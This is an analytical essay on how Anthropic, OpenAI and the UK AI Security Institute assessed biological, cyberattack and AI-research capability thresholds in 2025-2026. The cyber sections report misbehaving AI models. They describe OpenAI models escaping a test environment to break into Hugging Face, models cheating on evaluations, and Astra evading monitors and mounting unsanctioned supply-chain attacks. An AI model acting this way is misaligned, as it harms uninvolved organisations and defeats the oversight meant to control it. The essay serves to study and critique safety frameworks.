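In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added stronger safeguards against biological weapons without having determined that their models needed them. Anthropic did so in May for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI in July for ChatGPT agent. Each said it was acting as a precaution because its models had come too close to a threshold to rule out the danger. The companies had to act on conflicting test results because they had nothing like a proof checker to rely on.

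### The thresholds as worded in 2025

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), sets the threshold at "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches this threshold needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse and theft.

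OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold, called High. A model reaches it if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021 (Anthropic used 2023). OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could produce a biological threat with no human involved. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

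Neither company put a number on "significantly" or "meaningful". Anthropic also worded its threshold inconsistently. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) refers to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, so helping with one stage might be enough, whereas Anthropic's policy seems to require help with deployment as well.

Anthropic had a rule for doubtful cases. According to its announcement, the stronger protections apply both when a model reaches the threshold and when the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. The company therefore has to show that a model is safe enough, and unclear test results count in favor of more protection.

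### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic had judged its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold, but noticed some improvement on tests related to biological weapons. It decided to protect its next most advanced model under ASL-3, even if it had not yet established that this was necessary, and began preparing before it had the model. The protections include separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful biological information, along with more than 100 security controls.

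Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company's chief scientist thought the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists make biological weapons.

The most direct evidence came from an *uplift trial*, an experiment that measures how much better people do with a model than without it. According to Anthropic's published report on the model's tests, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Opus 4, or 2.53 times the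 control group's score. Every participant made critical errors.

In its risk analysis, Anthropic had treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and one of 5 times or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range, but the company considered the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible because the groups were small, and the control group's score had a margin of error of 13 points either way. If the control group's true average was 12%, the uplift was more than 5 times, and if it was 38%, the uplift was only about 1.7 times.

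The upper bound, five times the control group's score, is puzzling. The control group scored 25%, and Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that five times this is 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%. Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative bound, but if that means 80 percentage points above the control group, it would require a score of 105%.

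The other tests did not agree with one another:

| Test | Anthropic's bounds | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Concern if it matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Concern if it reaches the experts' average, 22.1% | Above it |

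On the first task, Opus 4 scored above the mark that was supposed to show that a model had the dangerous capability. On the weapons questions it did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic thought the human grading of that test was unreliable. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte tested the model for three days and found that it substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also that it made critical errors that would have kept many users from succeeding. Some outside testers said Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

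Anthropic did rule out the next level, ASL-4, for Opus 4. That level concerns substantial help to a moderately well-funded state weapons program. A specialist who spent two days with the model found it about as capable in this respect as Sonnet 3.7. The two models also scored similarly on questions about unusual biological engineering, but Anthropic gave this result little weight because of a possible "frog-boiling effect", in which a series of small changes crosses a threshold without anyone noticing. The company also ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, although the uplift trial used an early version that was probably less capable than the released one.

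### OpenAI's notice and ChatGPT agent

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach its High capability level. It still placed o3, one of its leading models, below that level.

A month later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High. OpenAI's report on the product's tests, *ChatGPT Agent*, acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been on the verge of High, and that several minor improvements could together take a model over the threshold.

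On many tests the agent was hardly better than o3. It did not beat earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, and it scored below the median expert on questions about correcting laboratory procedures. The biosecurity group SecureBio found it roughly equal to o3 except on tasks that benefit from finding and combining many sources. The agent answered four out of ten such questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the agent could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience. They expected beginners to need practical skills and judgment that it could not supply, and thought its mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months.

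*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes the agent's similarity to o3 and points to a bigger change in OpenAI's case for safety. OpenAI had previously been able to argue that its models were not capable enough to be dangerous, but this time its case relied on the safeguards, which had not happened before.

OpenAI's reasoning about small steps is sound, but it means that the threshold can be crossed without any single release standing out. When a company starts treating its models as High then depends partly on when it stops dismissing the steps. Press reports also tended to omit OpenAI's qualification that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully assist novices. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) explained the classification as meaning that the model could do so.

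### The Virology Capabilities Test

By the time of these decisions, models had beaten specialists on a hard written test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its questions are about solving practical problems in virology laboratories, and its writers tried to choose ones that nobody could answer by searching the internet. A typical question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one. A random guess would be right between one time in 16 and one time in 1,024.

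Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to eWeek, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of them.

Neither company took such scores to mean that a model had crossed its threshold. Anthropic had set the experts' average as its level of concern, but Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded it, so the company declared the test saturated. OpenAI used 350 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, and even GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored above the human average. If older and apparently safe models pass a test, passing it cannot be used to tell which later model is dangerous.

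Ho and Berg find a poor score on a written test of biological danger reassuring but a good score ambiguous, because answering questions is only a stand-in for making a weapon and is probably much easier. The opposite is true of tests that measure an ability directly, where a pass shows more than a failure does.

Scores from different reports are also hard to compare. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, covers only the VCT questions without images and warns that its results do not apply to the complete test, in which 172 of 279 questions include images.

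### Novices with and without AI

Uplift trials come closer to the real question, but few developers had run them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with one. (Ho and Berg mention another, for Meta's earlier model Llama 3.)

Two larger studies appeared in February 2026, both using models from around mid-2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on problems they solved at a computer. On the VCT, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and experts about 22%. Across all eight sets of tasks, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a little more than a threefold increase. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Only ten people took the written tests,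 though each worked on many questions over two months.

AI did not help on one long virology task, for which the researchers had given everyone the key published paper. Much of AI's benefit on other tasks may therefore have come from finding the right information, although a mistake in the instructions makes the result on the virology task less reliable. About 90% of the people with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards.

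The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), examined the question in a laboratory. It is the largest public trial of its kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions working alone on five tasks that represent the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

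Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), and so did five people without it (6.6%).

This is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks, because so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The trial also found signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

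The top of that range is just below 2.8, the uplift Anthropic treated as acceptable in its risk analysis. On this evidence, mid-2025 models were probably still below the threshold when ordinary novices used them, which would mean Anthropic acted early. But the two figures are only loosely comparable, because Anthropic's was for a whole plan and the trial's is for single tasks. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, because people are getting better at using AI and newer systems make fewer errors.

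The forecasts for this trial were too high. Biologists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated how much AI would help beginners, whereas most forecasters in mathematics had underestimated what AI would do by itself.

### Why the written and laboratory results differ

Part of the gap came from errors in the models' advice. The usual explanation is that lab work takes hands-on skill, which no written test can measure, and some of the evidence fits, since both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on hands-on skill, and over half of the people without AI managed it. The AI group had more trouble with a task that depended on choosing the right DNA sequences and ingredients, which the models often got wrong.

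Written tests also differ from laboratory work because they supply the question. Experts write it in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice at a laboratory bench may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never showed a model an image. But more use would not necessarily have helped, since the heaviest users did no better at growing cells than the rest.

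Modest improvements are also hard to detect in a long project, for the same reason that all-or-nothing scoring hides them in language models. Suppose a project has three stages and AI raises a novice's chance of completing each one from 40% to 50%. The chance of completing all three nearly doubles, from 6.4% to 12.5%, but in a group of 75 people that means only about five more successes, which a trial could easily miss.

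A laboratory trial also doesn't reproduce an attack. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and its materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Virologists cited by Ho and Berg say that such facilities are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. But a determined attacker could keep trying for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

### The dispute over the thresholds

Some critics accuse Anthropic of changing its rules as its models approached them. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article by a freelance journalist, notes that in 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Opus 4 came out, the policy described ASL-4 capabilities in general terms but lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" the company had also promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision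 had changed how the levels worked, and that its board must approve any change. Its change log also dates the addition of the threshold for helping state weapons programs to March 2025, before Opus 4 came out.

Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, eight days before the release, and the timing of this change is harder to defend. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the company had to stop, and the new one excluded more insiders. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the earlier requirement was unrealistic or just inconvenient.

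One reader of the article asked whether treating a model as ASL-3 is the same as reaching ASL-3. The distinction matters because if a promise takes effect only when a model reaches a level, a company can avoid the promise indefinitely by never declaring that a model has reached that level.

Critics also object that outsiders cannot check the decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework gives no details of the tests. Ho and Berg found that companies disclosed so little about most of their biological tests that readers had to trust the results, even though a company has an incentive to understate the danger. They accept that some details could help an attacker, but doubt that this explains all the secrecy. Anthropic may now share part of the criticism. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*,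 a secondhand account, the company admitted in 2026 that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected.

The developers reply that their policies are meant to work under uncertainty. Anthropic said its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution, and that it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. OpenAI said it was unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. Ho and Berg criticized the tests but concluded that Anthropic was largely justified.

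The developers have the better argument about the decisions of 2025. Unnecessary safeguards use some extra computing power and block some legitimate questions, while missing safeguards could contribute to a pandemic. This reasoning will be harder to act on at OpenAI's Critical level, which requires the company to stop development. A company willing to risk adding an unnecessary filter may want much firmer evidence before it halts its own research.

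### Has anyone dated the crossing?

The companies' later statements about these models do not establish whether or when a model crossed either threshold. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5* repeated that the company lacked definitive evidence but was treating the model as High. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* still used "treating" for biology, and by then for cybersecurity as well. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* likewise describes the Opus 4 decision as a precaution.

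It is clear when Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their safeguards, but not when, or whether, their models crossed the threshold. If Anthropic's models crossed it after May 2025 and OpenAI's after July, both companies acted in time. If ChatGPT agent had already crossed it, o3 may have too, since it performed about as well on many of the same tests. People had been using o3 since April, though OpenAI had given it early versions of the same safeguards.

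## Cyberattack: how models came to be rated dangerous in 2026

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cyberattack, the highest level in its safety framework, and released the model two days later. The rating was a firmer judgment than anyone has made about biological weapons, where the companies acted without establishing that a model had crossed a threshold. But in July a different OpenAI model had taken part in a break-in at another company, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a rating for that model.

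### The first model treated as High

OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyberattack, High and Critical. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a model as High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the search for flaws that real attackers could use.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw that has no fix yet, and a hardened system has strong protections. The second is to carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given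 only a general goal.

OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, to be below the High level but predicted that its models would cross it "in the near future". It released the next model in the series, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High. The forecast can't be scored like the mathematics forecasts because it gave no date or probability.

To choose its tests, OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required attackers to find advanced exploits, automate an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to do large-scale damage or escape notice. OpenAI picked one test for each of these three skills and set a "canary threshold" on each. A model had to pass all three to count as High, but passing did not prove that it was High, because the tests were easier than real attacks. The simulated networks, for instance,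 lacked the defenses and monitoring of a hardened target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

It scored the same as GPT-5.2-Codex on professional-level hacking puzzles, and 90% instead of 87% on the consistency test, a difference of about one of the 34 problems OpenAI used. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent to be rated High, so if that test decided the rating, a difference of about one problem changed it. The model improved more on the simulated networks, solving 12 of 15 scenarios compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, though a scenario counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

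Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, did not find a clear improvement over earlier models. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 86% of Irregular's network attack challenges, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 100% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model. It did slightly worse than both at finding and exploiting flaws, and it solved none of Irregular's longer, multi-stage scenarios.

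OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High. It applied the safeguards because it could not rule that out, the same standard it had already used for biological weapons. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, omitted this uncertainty in a post on X, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

In July, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it was still only "treating" its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. A month later, it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as High. It didn't explain what had settled the question, so there is no date for when its models reached that level.

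### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, 61 days after OpenAI first treated a model as High. To limit the risks of broad access, Anthropic offered the model only to a few major technology companies and about 40 other organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. Participants could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model.

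*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, describes how quickly the number of such discoveries grew. Through most of 2025, the reported number of flaws discovered by AI was in the single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. IAPS cautions that most evaluations of such abilities, including those of Mythos Preview, rely mainly on what the developer reports.

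The main outside check came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved expert-level hacking puzzles 73% of the time. Before April 2025, no model could complete any puzzle at that level.

A puzzle tests one skill at a time, so AISI had also built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated company had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

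AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached the cap, so these scores are lower bounds. AISI warned that tests without defenses would soon be so easy that they couldn't distinguish between the best models, and it planned harder ones.

Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI put the two at a similar level. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed Cooling Tower. AISI rightly declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck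 on the ordinary computers in the same network.

AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. Anthropic likewise says it did not specifically train Mythos Preview to hack. If AISI is right, a developer cannot stay below the threshold just by choosing not to build a hacking tool, and every company that builds a model that is better at programming has to test it for hacking ability, even if the company did not want the model to have it.

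AISI underestimated how quickly models were improving at hacking. It tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish reliably, measured by how long the same tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months (growing about 2.8 times a year), and by February it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months (about 5.9 times a year), according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the earlier projections. Even the faster trend was based on data going back only to late 2024.

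After Mythos Preview appeared, IAPS also forecast that, if trends held, agents able to conduct entire attacks with little or no human involvement might emerge by the end of the decade. The forecast concerned operations lasting weeks or months. The events of 2026 do not clearly include one that long, so the forecast may yet prove right, but models carried out a shorter operation about a hundred days after Anthropic's announcement.

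### The break-in of July 2026

In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The OpenAI models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate consequences were limited. OpenAI has repeatedly said that Astra was not involved. So the clearest demonstration of real-world attack ability came before any OpenAI model had a Critical rating, and from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

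It is unclear whether OpenAI assessed the prototype against the threshold. OpenAI (2026) gave no rating for it when disclosing the incident. A week later, the company said it had deactivated the prototype and would consult its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews models under the framework, once its investigation was complete. On 7 August it rated its previous models High, naming GPT-5.6 Sol but not the prototype. On 1 September it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical. OpenAI therefore hadn't rated the prototype Critical by then, but it may have either assessed the prototype and found it below the threshold or not assessed it at all.

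The prototype might have qualified as Critical. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and took it as a sign that abilities seen in simulations "do apply in real-world settings". The incident resembled the second condition for Critical, in which a model carries out a new attack by itself from a general goal. However, several models took part, and outsiders do not know how much each one contributed or whether the target was hardened in the framework's sense. Experts told Booth that the missing details made the severity hard to judge.

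If the prototype met the condition, an OpenAI model had crossed the threshold at least 22 days before the company first said publicly that one might have, and at least 47 days before the first Critical rating.

OpenAI acknowledged in a technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An employee told Booth anonymously that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and that the company always tried to patch them. This suggests that staff treated the escapes as faults to repair, when they were also evidence of what the models could do. Like the people in the smoke experiment, they had an ordinary explanation available.

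### Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI tested Astra in the first days of August and decided on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities. It announced this the next day, giving the news first to Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). DeepMind had waited months to announce AlphaGo's first win over a professional. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, extended its monitoring of the model and planned tests with government agencies.

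OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a broader slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

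The Hugging Face break-in most likely started this pause, rather than the framework's requirement that OpenAI halt development after a Critical rating. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, as OpenAI's wording suggests, the pause began by 4 August, before the company had reached any conclusion about Astra. OpenAI later wrote that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, although it told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The findings about Astra probably led to further restrictions. Some training of Astra continued under the stricter rules throughout, and the large run resumed on 28 August, four days before OpenAI announced the Critical rating.

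OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for that rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working exploits. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, during which it also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system from flaws it had discovered itself.

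This is strong evidence that Astra had the kind of capability the first condition describes. But the condition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and the published examples cover one browser, one operating system and one component of browsers. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. It did not say how many systems count as "many", just as it had never put a number on "meaningful" help with biological weapons.

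Irregular's tests of Astra found both a large improvement and a limit. The tasks in the first three rows involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and the last row covers multi-stage scenarios of the kind that had defeated GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The figures come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws, easy | 14% | 63% |
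| Unknown flaws, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Unknown flaws, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Neither model solved a challenge in the most difficult class, called Elite. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI says that Astra succeeded against hardened targets, so the two companies may be using "hardened" differently. Both conditions for Critical depend on what the word means.

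Astra was also only the first model that OpenAI rated as meeting the conditions, and may not have been the first that could meet them. OpenAI applies its levels only to its own models, so the rating does not show that this was the first time any model had posed such a risk, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* says. If Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is accurate, that model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser 147 days earlier, which sounds closer to "many" than OpenAI's published examples do. But finding a flaw is easier than building a working exploit, and Anthropic's reports do not show how much Mythos Preview could do alone across all those systems.

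OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities, and it added monitoring that could stop unauthorized actions. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

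### The institute's hardest network

AISI had meanwhile built its harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defenses. The designers did not plant a route to the goal, so a model had to find its own.

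AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December, 89 days after Astra's release. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI says the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

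The test is mainly relevant to the second condition for Critical, for which OpenAI had published less evidence. The models were given only an objective, and they did original security research to reach it. But the network, which AISI called its hardest, was easier to attack than that description suggests. It ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. AISI had switched off one standard protection for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI noted that a larger budget, better tools or a person guiding the models might have improved the results. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the test measures what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user could get from them.

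*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". In April, a success rate of three in ten on AISI's small, weakly defended network was a first. Less than eight months later, models were completing the hardened network every time.

### Whether the framework worked

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous event |
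|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex and treats it as High | – |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | 61 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | 100 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | 5 |
| 7 August | OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical for Astra | 17 |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | 25 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra | 2 |
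| 1 December | AISI publishes its results on Zero Energy | 89 |

The framework did much of what OpenAI had designed it to do for Astra. The company noticed the danger before release, warned the public 27 days ahead and strengthened its protections. It went from treating a model as High to rating one Critical in 208 days, so a framework that it reviewed once a year could have missed the second threshold.

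The rating also cost OpenAI something. The company estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what it was monitoring, and it accepted that the safeguards would block some legitimate work. Despite the incentive to understate the danger, OpenAI gave Astra the highest grade it had. (A high grade also advertises how powerful a model is, so the incentive is not entirely one-sided.)

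Outside evidence has since supported the grade. Zero Energy separated GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, from Astra, which it had rated Critical. But AISI published that evidence about three months after the release, so customers initially had to rely largely on OpenAI's judgment, along with Irregular's findings.

Astra's release depended on OpenAI's own judgment that its safeguards were sufficient, which is more doubtful than its assessment of Astra's abilities. OpenAI set up decoy targets to see whether models would attack the systems around a test instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of these tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people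 rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The tests were different, so both results can be accurate. But OpenAI had modeled its decoy test on the July incident, and a model that behaves well in that situation can still behave badly in another.

The July break-in is harder to reconcile with the view that the framework worked. The model was first exposed to the outside world during the test that was supposed to measure its danger, not at release, as people usually assume. A developer has to decide how securely to run such a test before knowing the result. OpenAI seems to have accepted this, since by 18 August it required its strictest security for all cyber-related work, whether or not the model had a Critical rating.

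The problem also occurred outside OpenAI. AISI, which does not sell models, later disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI had also found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that looks for a way around a test may show more ability than the test was designed to measure, as the OpenAI models did at Hugging Face.

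The rating came before Astra's release, but probably after the ability had already appeared. The framework gave customers and software makers some warning about a product, but it did not prevent an unrated model from attacking a real company several weeks earlier. The company's own account of the missed signs suggests that better monitoring could have done more than an earlier rating.

Restricting Astra also helps only for a limited time. AISI found that recent models with downloadable weights perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. If that gap holds, a model that hacks about as well as Astra will become available for anyone to download sometime between about January and April 2027, and OpenAI's safeguards will not apply to it.

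The public knows about the prototype partly because the break-in had a victim. Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose it. New laws in California and New York require companies to report a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion worth of property. The European Union requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the prototype.

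## AI research done by AI: a threshold without a single test

When OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability, it could point to a hardened browser that the model had broken into. No comparable result can show that AI has begun to drive AI research, because the companies define this threshold partly as a rate of progress, which takes months to measure. This threshold may matter most, because if AI speeds up the work of improving AI, the improved models could speed it up again, and developers would have less time to prepare for every other dangerous capability.

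On 5 November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a doubling, but well-informed people still disagree about whether the company has reached it.

### How the companies define it

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model is High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI accepts either of two signs of that. The leading indicator is an agent that does research better than human scientists. The lagging indicator is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, so that an advance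 like the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 would take about four weeks. By the time OpenAI could confirm the lagging indicator, it would already have made several such advances. The framework requires tighter security for a High model and a halt to development for a Critical one, as it does for biological weapons.

Before that version, OpenAI included self-improvement in a broader category called "Model Autonomy", which also covered acting alone for long periods and surviving without human help. It made self-improvement a separate category because a hard-to-track acceleration is a distinct danger and needs different tests.

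Anthropic has changed its definition more recently. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives the April wording. A model reached the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling the pace, for reasons related to automating research. Anthropic wanted the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress became extremely fast. It counted only the part of a speedup caused by AI, because hiring more people or buying more computing power can speed up progress without creating a loop.

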